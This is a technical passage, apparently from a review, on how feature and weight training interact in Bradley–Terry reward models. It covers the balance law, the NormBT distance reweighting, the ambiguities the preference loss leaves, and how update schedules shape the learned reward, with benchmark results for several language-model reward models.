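Separately, the two moves raise the margin by 0.475 and 0.005, or 0.480 in total, but together they raise it by 0.502. The remaining 0.023 (allowing for rounding) is the product of the two changes, 0.475 × 0.0475. It appears because the larger weight also multiplies the increase in the feature. In full, the change in the margin is

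ηs(a² + w²) + η²s²·w·a.

The first term is the change predicted from the two gradients, and the second is the extra product. The second term has the same sign as the margin, w·a, so it helps when the model already ranks the pair correctly and hurts when it does not.

If w instead starts at −0.1, the model ranks the pair wrongly, with a margin of −0.1. Updating only w raises the margin to 0.425, but updating both w and a raises it only to 0.403. The gradient for a is computed with the old, negative weight, so the update lowers a. Because the weight is positive after the update, a higher a would have given a larger margin.

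The extra term grows with the square of the step size, so it matters little within any one update when steps are small. In the example, it accounts for about 0.5% of the change at a step size of 0.1, compared with 4.5% at a step size of 1. *CRISP* uses much smaller learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00002.

The gradients depend on each other at any step size, because each update changes the next gradients. The joint step from w = 0.1 reduces the error factor from 0.475 to 0.354, but it also raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.575. The magnitude of the gradient for a therefore grows more than fourfold, to about 0.20, and the feature trains much faster.

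### The balance law

In the scalar model, the smaller of the two numbers grows faster because its gradient contains the larger one. The balance law makes this exact. Suppose the last layer of the network is a matrix V applied to the output g(x) of all the earlier layers:

φ(x) = V·g(x).

Each row of V produces one feature. Suppose also that training follows gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write Δg for the difference in g between the preferred and the rejected option, and let q be the average of s·Δg over all pairs. The margin of a pair is wᵀVΔg, so the two parts change at the rates

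dw/dt = Vq

dV/dt = wqᵀ.

The product rule gives the rate of change of wwᵀ, the matrix of products of pairs of weights, as Vqwᵀ + wqᵀVᵀ. For VVᵀ, the matrix of inner products between rows of V, it gives wqᵀVᵀ + Vqwᵀ. These are the same two terms, so the difference

wwᵀ − VVᵀ

stays constant throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any differentiable loss. Earlier proofs had required the entire network to be linear. Theirs needs only two consecutive layers with no nonlinear function between them, and the layers inside g can be as complicated as a designer likes and can train at the same time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a law of this kind from a symmetry of the loss. Here the symmetry is that doubling V and halving w leaves every reward unchanged.

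Each diagonal entry of the matrix gives the law for one feature: the square of its weight minus the squared length of its row in V is constant, so the two must grow or shrink together. In the scalar example, a² − w² starts at 0.99. By the time the margin reaches 2 under gradient flow, w has grown from 0.1 to 1.25 and a from 1 to 1.60. The weight grows faster at first, closing most of the gap, and then the two grow at similar rates.

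If w and V both start very close to zero, every entry of wwᵀ − VVᵀ stays close to zero, including the off-diagonal ones, so VVᵀ remains almost equal to wwᵀ. This is possible only if every row of V is nearly a multiple of the same vector. The features then all compute nearly the same quantity at different scales, however many the designer allows. The redundant features in the driving study fit this pattern, although that network does not meet the law's conditions.

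The last layers of a pretrained language model already contain large numbers, so VVᵀ starts much larger than wwᵀ, and the law preserves this imbalance. The features can therefore stay different from one another while a single reward trains them, mostly because they already differed at the start.

The exact law fails under ordinary training conditions for several reasons, one of which is that gradient descent takes finite steps. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) both note that the invariance does not carry over to this case. One joint step of size 1 in the scalar example reduces a² − w² from 0.99 to 0.77. Each step multiplies this difference by 1 − η²s², so at a step size of 0.01 it shrinks by only about 0.002% per step. For the related problem of splitting a matrix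 into two factors under a squared-error loss, Du and colleagues proved that the imbalance stays small if the step sizes shrink fast enough.

Keeping wwᵀ − VVᵀ constant also requires equal step sizes for w and V. If w has step size α and V has step size β, the constant quantity becomes wwᵀ/α − VVᵀ/β, so the part with the larger step size grows more. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at a rate λ, makes wwᵀ − VVᵀ shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), so training gradually removes the initial imbalance.

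The result holds only if nothing nonlinear comes between V and w. Du and colleagues proved a weaker version for ReLU units, in which only the diagonal entries stay constant, but it relies on a unit's output doubling when its input doubles. This is not true of tanh, which Katz and colleagues placed after the last layer of their network. The slope of tanh is 1 − φ², so at a feature value of 0.95 the gradient for V shrinks to about a tenth, while the gradient for w does not shrink. Once the feature is near its limit, most further growth in the margin has to come from the weight. Katz and colleagues also updated the network and the weights on separate schedules, which breaks the equal-step condition.

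Transformers don't meet the conditions either, because they add the output of earlier layers to that of the last one, so φ is not simply V·g(x). *CRISP* trains with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter and can include weight decay. The law is still a good guide to the tendency of a feature and its weight to reinforce each other's growth, but it cannot predict their sizes in such a model. This mutual growth can also help a proxy feature outgrow an intended one.

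### Pairs with similar features

The length of a pair's gradient measures how strongly the pair influences the model's update. For the weights, that length is s·|Δφ|, the error factor times the distance between the two options' features. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses the same factorisation to compute gradient sizes for a linear reward model. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distance factor harms the training of language-model reward models, because a pair with similar features produces only a small update even when the model ranks it wrongly.

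Suppose the model misranks a pair with a margin of −0.5, so s ≈ 0.62. If the features of the two options are 0.5 apart, the gradient for w has a length of about 0.31. In a second pair, the features are 5 apart and the model ranks the options correctly with a margin of 2, so s ≈ 0.12. The gradient for this pair has a length of about 0.60, nearly twice that of the misranked pair.

The closer pair is at an even greater disadvantage in margin. An update of w changes a pair's own margin by ηs·|Δφ|², because the distance |Δφ| determines both how far w moves and how much the margin responds. At the same error factor, the pair that is 5 apart gains 100 times as much margin per step as the pair that is 0.5 apart.

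For the network, Xie and colleagues have a bound and no exact result. They assume that the derivatives of the features differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the features,

|J_A − J_B| ≤ L·|Δφ|,

and it follows that the gradient for θ is no longer than s·|w|·L·|Δφ|. Combined with the weights, the whole gradient has a length of at most

s·|Δφ|·√(1 + L²|w|²).

The assumption they call local smoothness is stronger than the name suggests. It requires any two options with similar features to have similar derivatives, even if the options themselves are very different, whereas smoothness usually requires this only of similar inputs. The feature φ_θ(x) = θx violates the assumption near θ = 0. Two options whose x differs by 1 have features only θ apart, but their derivatives always differ by 1, so L must be at least 1/θ. In such a case, the network could quickly learn to separate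 two options that currently have similar features, and the bound gives little information about how quickly.

An upper bound also doesn't guarantee that distant pairs have large gradients, so Xie and colleagues measured the relationship. For Google's small language model Gemma-2b-it, feature distance correlated at 0.93 with the length of the full gradient of the margin. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was only 0.68 at the start of reward training but rose to 0.93 after some training. Distance is a good approximation of gradient length for these two models, though it is less reliable at the start, when the features still come from a different task.

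They also sorted pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, into groups with almost the same error factor. Within each group, the gradients grew with distance. Of the benchmark's four categories, Reasoning had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient. One Reasoning pair asks for a function in the programming language Go that finds the largest prime factor of a number. The two programs differ by a single letter and have almost the same features. The first tests whether the candidate factor is prime. The second tests the original number, which is never prime, so the program always returns 1.

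This dependence on distance is not clearly a fault in the loss. With frozen features and a correct Bradley–Terry model, distant pairs have larger gradients because they give more information about w, and maximum likelihood uses that information efficiently. Reweighting pairs based only on their features would eventually give the same w, but would usually need more data. The case for changing the loss is stronger when the features have to change and training stops after a single pass, because the network may never train on a close pair enough to learn the difference that mattered.

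### Reweighting pairs by distance

NormBT, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (|Δφ| + ε),

where μ is a running average of the feature distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. If μ is 2, a pair 0.5 apart gets a multiplier of 4 and a pair 5 apart gets 0.4. The gradient for the weights then has a length of about s·μ for both, so only the error factor distinguishes them.

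During backpropagation, the algorithm treats the multiplier as a constant. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving the features within every pair further apart, since a larger distance means a smaller multiplier. Ideally, the multiplier would use the length of the full gradient of the margin, but computing that requires an extra backward pass for every pair, whereas the feature distance is already available from the forward pass.

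NormBT is only a partial correction if the aim is equal progress across pairs. An update of w changes a pair's margin by ηsμ·|Δφ|, which still grows with distance, though no longer with its square. In the network, the multiplier removes the effect of distance only to the extent that distance approximates the size of the gradient.

Xie and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Unified-Feedback combines several open collections of comparisons, and Skywork is a curated collection. They trained each model for one pass using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and tuned the learning rate for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

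| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 74.70 | 76.96 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

For Llama trained on Unified-Feedback with the ordinary loss, the paper reports an average of 75.24, but the four category scores average 74.70, so the reported average understates NormBT's gain.

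Accuracy on Reasoning improved in all four settings, as the analysis predicts. Where the two Gemma models disagreed, NormBT's additional correct answers were concentrated among pairs with small distances. Accuracy in the other categories changed less and sometimes fell. For Gemma on Unified-Feedback, accuracy on Chat-Hard, a category of deliberately tricky chat comparisons, fell from 40.35% to 39.80%, both below the 50% expected from guessing, so NormBT did not help with every kind of difficult pair.

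Training runs can differ by chance, so Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs. Reasoning improved by 5.16 points with a standard error of 2.13, and the average improved by 1.46 with a standard error of 0.61. Both gains are about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. The average on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose from 30.08% to 34.17%. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences between answers, the overall score rose from 57.87% to 58.98%, but accuracy on code was 50.19% with the ordinary loss and 50.05% with NormBT. The lack of improvement on code is a reason for caution, because pairs of nearly identical programs were the main motivation for the method. Reward models trained with NormBT were better at picking the best of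 up to 402 answers, but a larger reward model judged their choices, and nobody trained a language model against them.

The ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, give some idea of where the gain comes from. These are the results for Gemma on Unified-Feedback:

| Training method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Ordinary loss with gradient clipping | 77.96 | 72.69 |
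| NormBT without the running average | 65.04 | 67.78 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity instead of distance | 75.37 | 71.88 |
| NormBT | 80.71 | 73.57 |

Without the running average μ, the method does much worse than the ordinary loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this to drift in the typical distance between features during training. Hong and colleagues also found that Bradley–Terry training spreads out the lengths of the feature vectors. If the multiplier is 1/|Δφ|, doubling all distances halves every multiplier. Removing μ also rescales the loss from the start, much like changing the learning rate. Xie and colleagues report no new learning-rate search for this ablation, so a poorly chosen learning rate may explain part of the drop.

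Gradient clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set limit, achieved nearly half of NormBT's gain on Reasoning. It acts on the combined gradient of a batch, without distinguishing between individual pairs. Some of NormBT's benefit may therefore come from preventing a few very large updates, and the rest from giving close pairs more influence.

### When distant pairs should count for more

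Two options can have similar features either because the network misses an important difference or because the options barely differ. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that NormBT cannot distinguish these cases. When two answers are near-duplicates, people choose between them almost at random, and a large multiplier makes the network fit this noise more strongly. The datasets in the experiments were favourable because most pairs came from human annotation or careful curation, and the researchers removed pairs with identical ratings. Raw comparisons from users would probably contain many more near-random choices of this kind.

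Distant pairs can also carry the most important information. In a safety comparison, one answer may refuse a dangerous request while the other gives instructions. The features of a refusal and a full answer are typically far apart, so NormBT reduces the pair's influence. The loss in accuracy was small in the experiments. For Llama on Skywork, accuracy fell from 89.86% to 88.78% on Safety and from 86.03% to 83.80% on Chat, two categories with larger distances. The loss could be greater in a dataset with few safety comparisons, where the model has to learn more from each one.

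The same applies to a robot that learns from a few dozen answers. A trajectory that ends in a collision differs greatly from one that stays clear of the other car, and a designer wants the model to learn quickly from that comparison. With hand-coded features, the distance between two trajectories' features may directly reflect how much the choice between them matters. Dividing by that distance would give a choice between a crash and a safe pass about as much influence on the weights as a choice between two slightly different positions in the lane, provided the model was equally wrong about both.

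## What the loss leaves undetermined

The preference loss depends only on the model's margins on the training pairs, so any change to the features and weights that preserves those margins also preserves the loss. Some of these changes can reverse the sign of a weight without ever affecting which option a robot or chatbot would choose. Others alter the rewards of options that nobody has compared.

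### Changes that keep every reward difference

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the loss, because it shifts both options' rewards equally and cancels in the margin. The theory of Sun and colleagues therefore recovers the true reward only up to a constant. For language models, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the reward can shift by a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. A reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a proof then doesn't mean that the poem is the better answer. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues argue for, would fix these constants relative to one another.

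Scale can also move between the two parts of the model. Doubling w and halving φ leaves every reward the same, and so does reversing the signs of both. These are special cases of a much larger freedom. For any invertible matrix A, replace the features φ by Aφ and the weights w by A⁻ᵀw, the transposed inverse of A times w. The new reward is

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = wᵀφ,

which is the old reward. If the last layer of the network is a matrix V, the network makes this change by using AV instead. A model with 2,000 features has a matrix A with four million entries, and almost any values will do.

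In the earlier driving example, the reward was 2 × clearance + speed. Write φ₁ for clearance and φ₂ for speed. Then

2φ₁ + φ₂ = −φ₁ + (3φ₁ + φ₂).

A network that computes 3φ₁ + φ₂ as its second feature needs weights of −1 and 1 to give the same rewards. Trajectory A has a clearance of 2.4 and a speed of 1.3, so its second feature is now 3(2.4) + 1.3 = 8.5 and its reward is −2.4 + 8.5 = 6.1, as before. Trajectory B's reward is still 5.5. The weight on clearance has changed from +2 to −1, although both models reward a car equally for keeping its distance.

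The two models can still learn different things from the next answer. Suppose one training step on the pair A, B, with a step size of 0.1, updates only the weights. With the original features, this step does not change the margin of a second pair, which differs by 0.9 in speed and 1.2 in clearance, because its feature difference is perpendicular to that of the first pair. With the new features, the two difference vectors are (0.9, 1.5) and (1.2, 4.5), which are far from perpendicular, so the same step raises the second margin by about 0.28. Only rotations and reflections of the features leave this kind of generalisation unchanged.

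### When a weight measures importance

A weight is the change in reward when its feature rises by 1 and all the other features stay the same. In the second model, if clearance rises by 1 and 3φ₁ + φ₂ stays the same, speed must fall by 3. The extra clearance adds 2 to the reward and the lost speed subtracts 3, so the weight on clearance is −1. This weight is correct, but few people would think to ask how clearance affects reward when 3φ₁ + φ₂ is held fixed.

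Designers can read weights as importance if they have fixed what each feature computes and if the comparisons varied the features separately enough to tell their effects apart. They also have to account for units, because measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second divides its weight by 3.6 without making speed less important. Multiplying each weight by the typical difference in its feature between two options removes this dependence on units.

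When features are learned, the weights alone carry very little information. With a single learned feature, the loss determines the product of weight and feature up to a constant, but not the sign or size of the weight. With several learned features, even the separate products depend on how the network happens to mix the features.

The weight on a fixed feature can also become ambiguous when the model includes a learned feature. In the driving model of Katz and colleagues, suppose the learned feature has a weight of 1 and the hand-coded heading feature has a weight of 2. If the network adds half of the heading feature to its output, the heading weight can fall to 1.5 without changing any reward. The network receives the heading as an input, so it can make this change wherever its output stays within its limits. Heading weights of 1.5 and 2 could then represent the same preference.

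Reward differences between options do not have this problem. A designer can find out how much clearance matters by changing only the clearance in a trajectory and recomputing the reward. In both models in the example, the reward increases by 2 for each unit of clearance.

### Why extra features become redundant

The reward uses the features only through one weighted sum. If φ(x) = V·g(x), where g(x) is the output of the earlier layers, then the reward is

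r(x) = wᵀV·g(x) = u·g(x), with u = Vᵀw.

A single feature that computes u·g(x), with a weight of 1, gives the same rewards as fifty features, so the other forty-nine only add parameters.

Training also does little to make the features differ. The derivative of a pair's loss with respect to its feature difference is −s·w, so one person's choices all push the features along the same direction, w. Choices about collisions and lane keeping differ in how hard they push, but neither pushes one feature towards collisions and another towards lanes. Combinations of features perpendicular to w don't affect the reward and receive no direct push, although they may drift as the network's shared parameters change. A second person with different weights would push the features along a second direction.

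The balance law of Du and colleagues also leads to redundant features when w and V start close to zero. The argument about rewards applies only partly to the driving study, where a second learned feature brought no significant gain. The learned features in that study end in a tanh, and a sum of two tanh curves can take shapes that a single one cannot. But tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, so two features are again redundant there.

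### What removes the freedom

Designers often restrict the features or weights for other reasons, and each restriction removes some of the freedom.

| Restriction | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs bounded by tanh | unlimited growth of the features | mixtures that stay within the bounds |
| Non-negative weights | reversing the sign of a feature and its weight | rescaling and many mixtures |
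| Weight vector of length 1 | moving overall scale into w | most mixtures, including ones that reverse a sign |
| Hand-coded features held fixed | any change to those features | a learned feature that duplicates them |
| Weight decay on w and V | unequal scales in w and V | rotations of the features |

Bounding a feature and also fixing its weight caps the margin. A single tanh feature differs by at most 2 between two options, so with a weight fixed at 1, the margin cannot exceed 2. The model then can never give a choice a probability above about 88%, however consistent the person is. Katz and colleagues avoid this limit because the weight on their learned feature can grow.

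Weight decay is less direct. In its standard form it adds the penalty (λ/2)(|w|² + ‖V‖²) to the loss, where ‖V‖² is the sum of the squared entries of V and λ sets the strength. The rewards depend only on u = Vᵀw, and many pairs of w and V give the same u. The cheapest of them satisfies

|u| = |Vᵀw| ≤ ‖V‖·|w| ≤ ½(|w|² + ‖V‖²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because (|w| − ‖V‖)² is never negative. The penalty is therefore at least λ|u|. It equals λ|u| when |w|² = |u| and V = wuᵀ/|w|², so squared penalties on the two parts amount to an unsquared penalty on the length of their product. In the scalar case, w = 1 and a = 4 give a product of 4 with a penalty of 8.5λ, while w = a = 2 give the same product with a penalty of 4λ.

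At this optimum every row of V is a multiple of u, so weight decay favours redundant features as well. Weight decay fixes the length of w but not its direction. One optimal model may put all its weight on the first feature and another may spread it evenly over fifty, so neither pattern is evidence about what people care about.

An unsquared penalty can also suppress weak preferences entirely. With g fixed, every error factor is 0.5 at u = 0, so the gradient of the loss is −½ times the average difference in g. If the length of that gradient is at most λ, the best u is exactly zero, and the model gives every option the same reward. A squared penalty on u, as in ordinary logistic regression with frozen features, has no such threshold because its slope is zero at u = 0.

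### Separable data and endless growth

Without a penalty or a bound, the loss may have no finite minimum. Suppose the model ranks every training pair correctly, which is possible only on separable data. Doubling w then doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. With repeated doubling, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. In the driving example, a margin of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.44. Weights ten times as large give a margin of 6 and a loss of about 0.0025, while the ranking stays the same.

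The best margin for a pair is finite when repeated votes on it conflict, for example when 60% favor A and 40% favor B. But most datasets contain one vote per pair, and a large network can usually fit them all, in which case the loss has no finite minimum. Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers does not create one either. It weakens the gradient at large margins, but the predicted probability still reaches its ceiling of 0.95 only as the margin goes to infinity.

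The margin grows more slowly as the error factor shrinks, but it slows less when the features and weights both train. In the scalar model, the margin is w·a, so it starts at 5 if w = a = √5. Under gradient flow, it takes about 4,380 units of time to reach 10 if only w trains and about 1,230 if both train, because the growth of each speeds up the growth of the other.

The final size of the rewards on separable data therefore depends on when training stops. Their size doesn't affect a system that picks the best of several answers, but it can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. The usual objective there is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting version, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

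A prior can give the loss the minimum it lacks. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) have the model output a probability distribution over the chance that a person prefers the first answer, and penalise it for departing from a uniform distribution. They prove that the penalised loss for a pair has exactly one minimum, at a finite margin. With a penalty strength of 1, the best predicted probability is 2/3, the classical Bayesian estimate from a uniform prior and one observation. With a strength of 0.1, it is 11/12, a margin of about 2.4. The proof assumes that the output for each pair can be optimised separately, but a real network has to fit all pairs with the same parameters.

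### Feature growth in language-model reward models

The loss doesn't determine whether the weights or the features grow, but in practice it seems to be the features. Hong and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Qwen language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The length of w stayed within about 2% of its starting value of 1. In the two models they tracked, the distance between the features of preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training and became more variable.

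They attribute the stability of the reward weights to a small gradient. The gradient is the error factor times the feature distance, and the distance is small early in training while the error factor is small later. The low learning rate may matter as much. Their 3-billion-parameter models trained for 400 steps at a rate that peaked at 0.000003 and then declined. With an Adam-type optimiser, the usual choice for such models, each reward weight could move by only about 0.0006 in total, compared with a typical starting size of 0.02. The features can still change a lot, because they depend on billions of parameters that can each move by a similar amount.

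Hong and colleagues argue that this growth causes overfitting. They point in particular to how much the feature vectors vary in length, because a few very long vectors can produce extreme rewards. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds λ times the square of each batch's average reward to the loss.

As printed, this penalty does not limit the margins. It depends only on the sum of the two rewards in each pair, so rewards of +50 and −50 incur no penalty. The model can satisfy it by adjusting the constants, and the loss on separable data still has no finite minimum. But the gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each answer's own reward, which matches a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards. That penalty does limit the margins. With λ = 0.001 and a separate optimum for each pair, the best margin would be about 5.8. The paper's argument that the method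 restrains extreme rewards relies on this second penalty.

Hong and colleagues tested the method using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true preferences. They trained on 51,200 pairs, then tested on new answers to the same prompts and on new prompts answered by language models absent from the training data. For the second test they report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

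| Base model | Familiar prompts: accuracy, ordinary loss | Familiar prompts: accuracy, with penalty | New prompts and writers: τ, ordinary loss | New prompts and writers: τ, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama, 3B | 84.8% | 84.9% | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen, 3B | 85.0% | 85.4% | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The penalty helped more on unfamiliar data, as expected if it reduces overfitting, but the gains were small. An increase in τ from 0.587 to 0.611 means the model correctly orders about 1.2 more pairs per hundred. A variant of the loss designed to push rewards further apart did worse than the ordinary loss for all four models, which supports the general diagnosis. Dividing the margin by the size of the two rewards did worst, so the scale of the rewards seems to carry useful information.

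In a further experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty at the largest λ barely changed the overall score on RM-Bench, which was 70.0%, against 70.1% without the penalty. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs, and the correct answer does in the easy pairs, so the model may simply have become less sensitive to style. Hong and colleagues value the hard pairs more because earlier research found that accuracy on them best predicts how well a trained language model performs.

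Hong and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions along which the feature vectors spread. On the training data it was 23 with the ordinary loss and 33 with the penalty, while on RM-Bench it was about 34 for both. All of these values are far above 1, as expected for features that were already diverse before reward training. Hong and colleagues take the ordinary model's lower rank on its training data as a sign of overfitting. However, their ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was another team's published checkpoint, so other differences in training could explain part of the gaps in both rank and RM-Bench performance.

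They then trained a small language model with each 8-billion-parameter reward model. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 9.02% with the penalty and 8.41% without, a small gap for a test of 805 prompts. The average answer length was 1,337 with the penalty and 2,180 without, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

When Xie and colleagues tried the same penalty on Gemma-2b-it, average RewardBench accuracy was 72.23% with it and 72.25% without it. Safety rose by about one point and Reasoning fell by one. They tested the penalty on only one small model and one dataset, but the overall score on RM-Bench was also flat. The penalty may still make a reward model more useful for training a chatbot.

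### Ambiguity that changes behaviour

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in its intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalise this test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They call a reward function partially identifiable when even unlimited data leaves several candidates that fit, and they work out which candidates remain for each kind of data.

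How much comparisons determine about the reward depends on which trajectories people compare. If they compare all possible stretches of behaviour, of any length, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlimited data determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. Even adding 1 to every step would change the predicted preferences, because it favours longer stretches. If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, the reward can also include a bonus that is added on entering a state and subtracted on leaving it. With suitable discounting, these bonuses add the same amount to every trajectory, so the best behaviour doesn't change.

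Comparisons reveal less about the reward when people never make mistakes. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the margin must be log 3, but if they always choose A, the data give only the order. This is the infinite-data counterpart of separable data, where the scale of the reward is also undetermined. The order alone may not determine the best choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two models rank three outcomes identically, but one gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and the other gives them 0, 9 and 10. An even chance of the best and worst outcomes has an expected reward of 5 in both models, which is better than getting the middle outcome for certain in the first model but worse in the second.

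Comparisons also don't constrain the reward for events that cannot occur in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a robot later works somewhere with very different reachable states, its reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. Their theorems assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a correct model of human error, so an actual dataset usually leaves more undetermined than the theorems imply.

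Two driving rewards can fit the same comparison yet differ by more than a harmless change. The pair A, B has differences of −1.2 in speed and 0.9 in clearance. Weights of 1 on speed and 2 on clearance give it a margin of 0.6. So do weights of −0.5 and 0, because −0.5 × −1.2 = 0.6. For a pair with differences of 0.9 and 1.2, however, the first model gives a margin of 3.3 and the second gives −0.45. The second model gives clearance no weight and rewards slower driving. No matrix A turns one reward into the other, and a planner would drive the car differently under each.

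More comparisons can settle this case because the features are fixed. A trained network can also change what its features compute on unfamiliar inputs, which may not look very unusual. *reWordBench* (2025), a test of reward models on altered inputs, gives an example where a leading reward model reverses its preference when only a few words change.

Hong and colleagues' ordinary models show a similar weakness on a larger scale. On new prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a τ of 0.705 for answers from the same language models as in training, but 0.587 for answers from other language models. This is a drop in pairwise accuracy from about 85% to 79%. All four models did worse on answers from language models not used in training, although some of the decline may have come from answers that were closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

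## Update order, step sizes and starting values

Many settings of the features and weights fit the same comparisons equally well. The setting a training run reaches depends on the starting values of the features and weights, their step sizes, and which is updated first.

### Six schedules

| Schedule | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Joint steps | Compute both gradients on a batch of comparisons, update θ and w together, repeat |
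| Alternating blocks | Update w for several steps with θ fixed, then θ for several steps with w fixed, repeat |
| Rare weight updates | Update θ in every pass over the data, but w only in every k-th pass |
| Solved weights | Find the best w for the current features, take one step on θ, repeat |
| Frozen features | Train θ on other data, freeze it, then fit w to the comparisons |
| Weights first | Fit w with θ frozen, then train both together |

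Most language-model reward models use joint steps. Katz and colleagues updated the weights rarely, with k = 20, because most of their weights already had good starting values. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes freezing the features later, while a chatbot trains against the reward model, and updating only the linear head, because repeatedly retraining the whole model would take too much compute. The paper also cites findings that retraining just the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust.

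### One loss, five different rewards

Suppose people value accuracy and clarity equally in a chatbot's answers, and the true reward is 2 × accuracy + 2 × clarity. A pretrained network computes a single feature,

φ = a × accuracy + b × clarity,

with a = b = 1, so a weight of w = 2 would reproduce the true reward exactly. But the two answers in every training pair differ by 1 in accuracy and not at all in clarity. People choose the more accurate answer 88% of the time, so the loss is lowest at a margin of wa = 2.

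Clarity never differs within a pair, so b gets no gradient and stays at 1. The trained model's reward is therefore 2 × accuracy + w × clarity, and the comparisons don't determine w.

Under the balance law for unequal step sizes, wwᵀ/η_w − VVᵀ/η_V stays constant during training, where η_w is the step size for the weights w and η_V is the step size for the network's last layer V. Here V consists of a and b, and b doesn't change, so w²/η_w − a²/η_V is also constant. This and wa = 2 determine the final values of w and a. The table shows the results when training starts at w = 0.1 and a = 1.

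| Schedule | Final w | Final a | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights first | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 × accuracy + 2 × clarity |
| Joint, weights 10 times faster | 1.75 | 1.14 | 2 × accuracy + 1.75 × clarity |
| Joint, equal step sizes | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 × accuracy + 1.25 × clarity |
| Joint, weights 10 times slower | 0.77 | 2.61 | 2 × accuracy + 0.77 × clarity |
| Features first | 0.10 | 20.00 | 2 × accuracy + 0.1 × clarity |

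If the weights learn quickly, most of the fitting happens through them before the feature has changed much, whereas if they learn slowly, it happens through changes in the feature. All five models have the same training loss, and held-out pairs of the same kind don't distinguish them either. Their predictions differ on pairs where one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. For example, if one answer is 1 point less accurate but 1.3 points clearer, its true reward is 0.6 higher, but the model trained with equal step sizes predicts a reward about 0.4 lower.

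The last row also shows a danger of alternating blocks. If the first block trains the features against an arbitrary weight until they fit, later blocks cannot correct the result, because at a margin of 2 the average gradient is zero for both the features and the weight. Shorter blocks behave more like joint steps.

This example favours fast weights because the pretrained feature already treats clarity correctly. If people cared only about accuracy, the bottom row would be almost right and the top row would be the worst.

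Language-model reward models are probably closer to the slow-weight end. In the training runs of Hong and colleagues, the learning rate was so low that w could turn by less than two degrees, so nearly all the learning had to happen in the features. Giving the linear head a higher learning rate than the rest of the model should shift some of the fitting to the weights.

### Solving for the weights before each feature step

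With solved weights, the network trains on the best loss that its current features allow. If the weights carry a penalty of strength λ, this loss is

F(θ) = min over w of [L(θ, w) + (λ/2)|w|²],

where L is the preference loss. Let w* be the best weights for the current θ. A change in θ affects F directly, through the features, and indirectly, because w* changes too. By the chain rule, the indirect effect is the change in w* times the slope of the bracket with respect to w. That slope is zero at w*, since w* is the minimum. The gradient of F is therefore the ordinary feature gradient with w* treated as a constant, a result known as the envelope theorem. There is no need to differentiate through the procedure that found the weights. If it stops early, the feature gradient is off by an amount roughly proportional to the remaining error in w.

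Solving for the weights also changes what the network learns. At w*, the average of s·Δφ over all pairs equals λw*. When λ is small, this average and the gain from rescaling or mixing the existing features are both close to zero. The network's steps then mostly change the features in ways that reweighting could not.

Without a penalty, the method fails on separable data because the loss keeps falling as w grows, so there is no best w. The lowest achievable loss is zero for any features that separate the data, good or bad, so F provides no training signal for improving them. A penalty makes the best w finite and unique. For a single pair with a feature difference of 1 and λ = 0.1, the best w is about 1.63.

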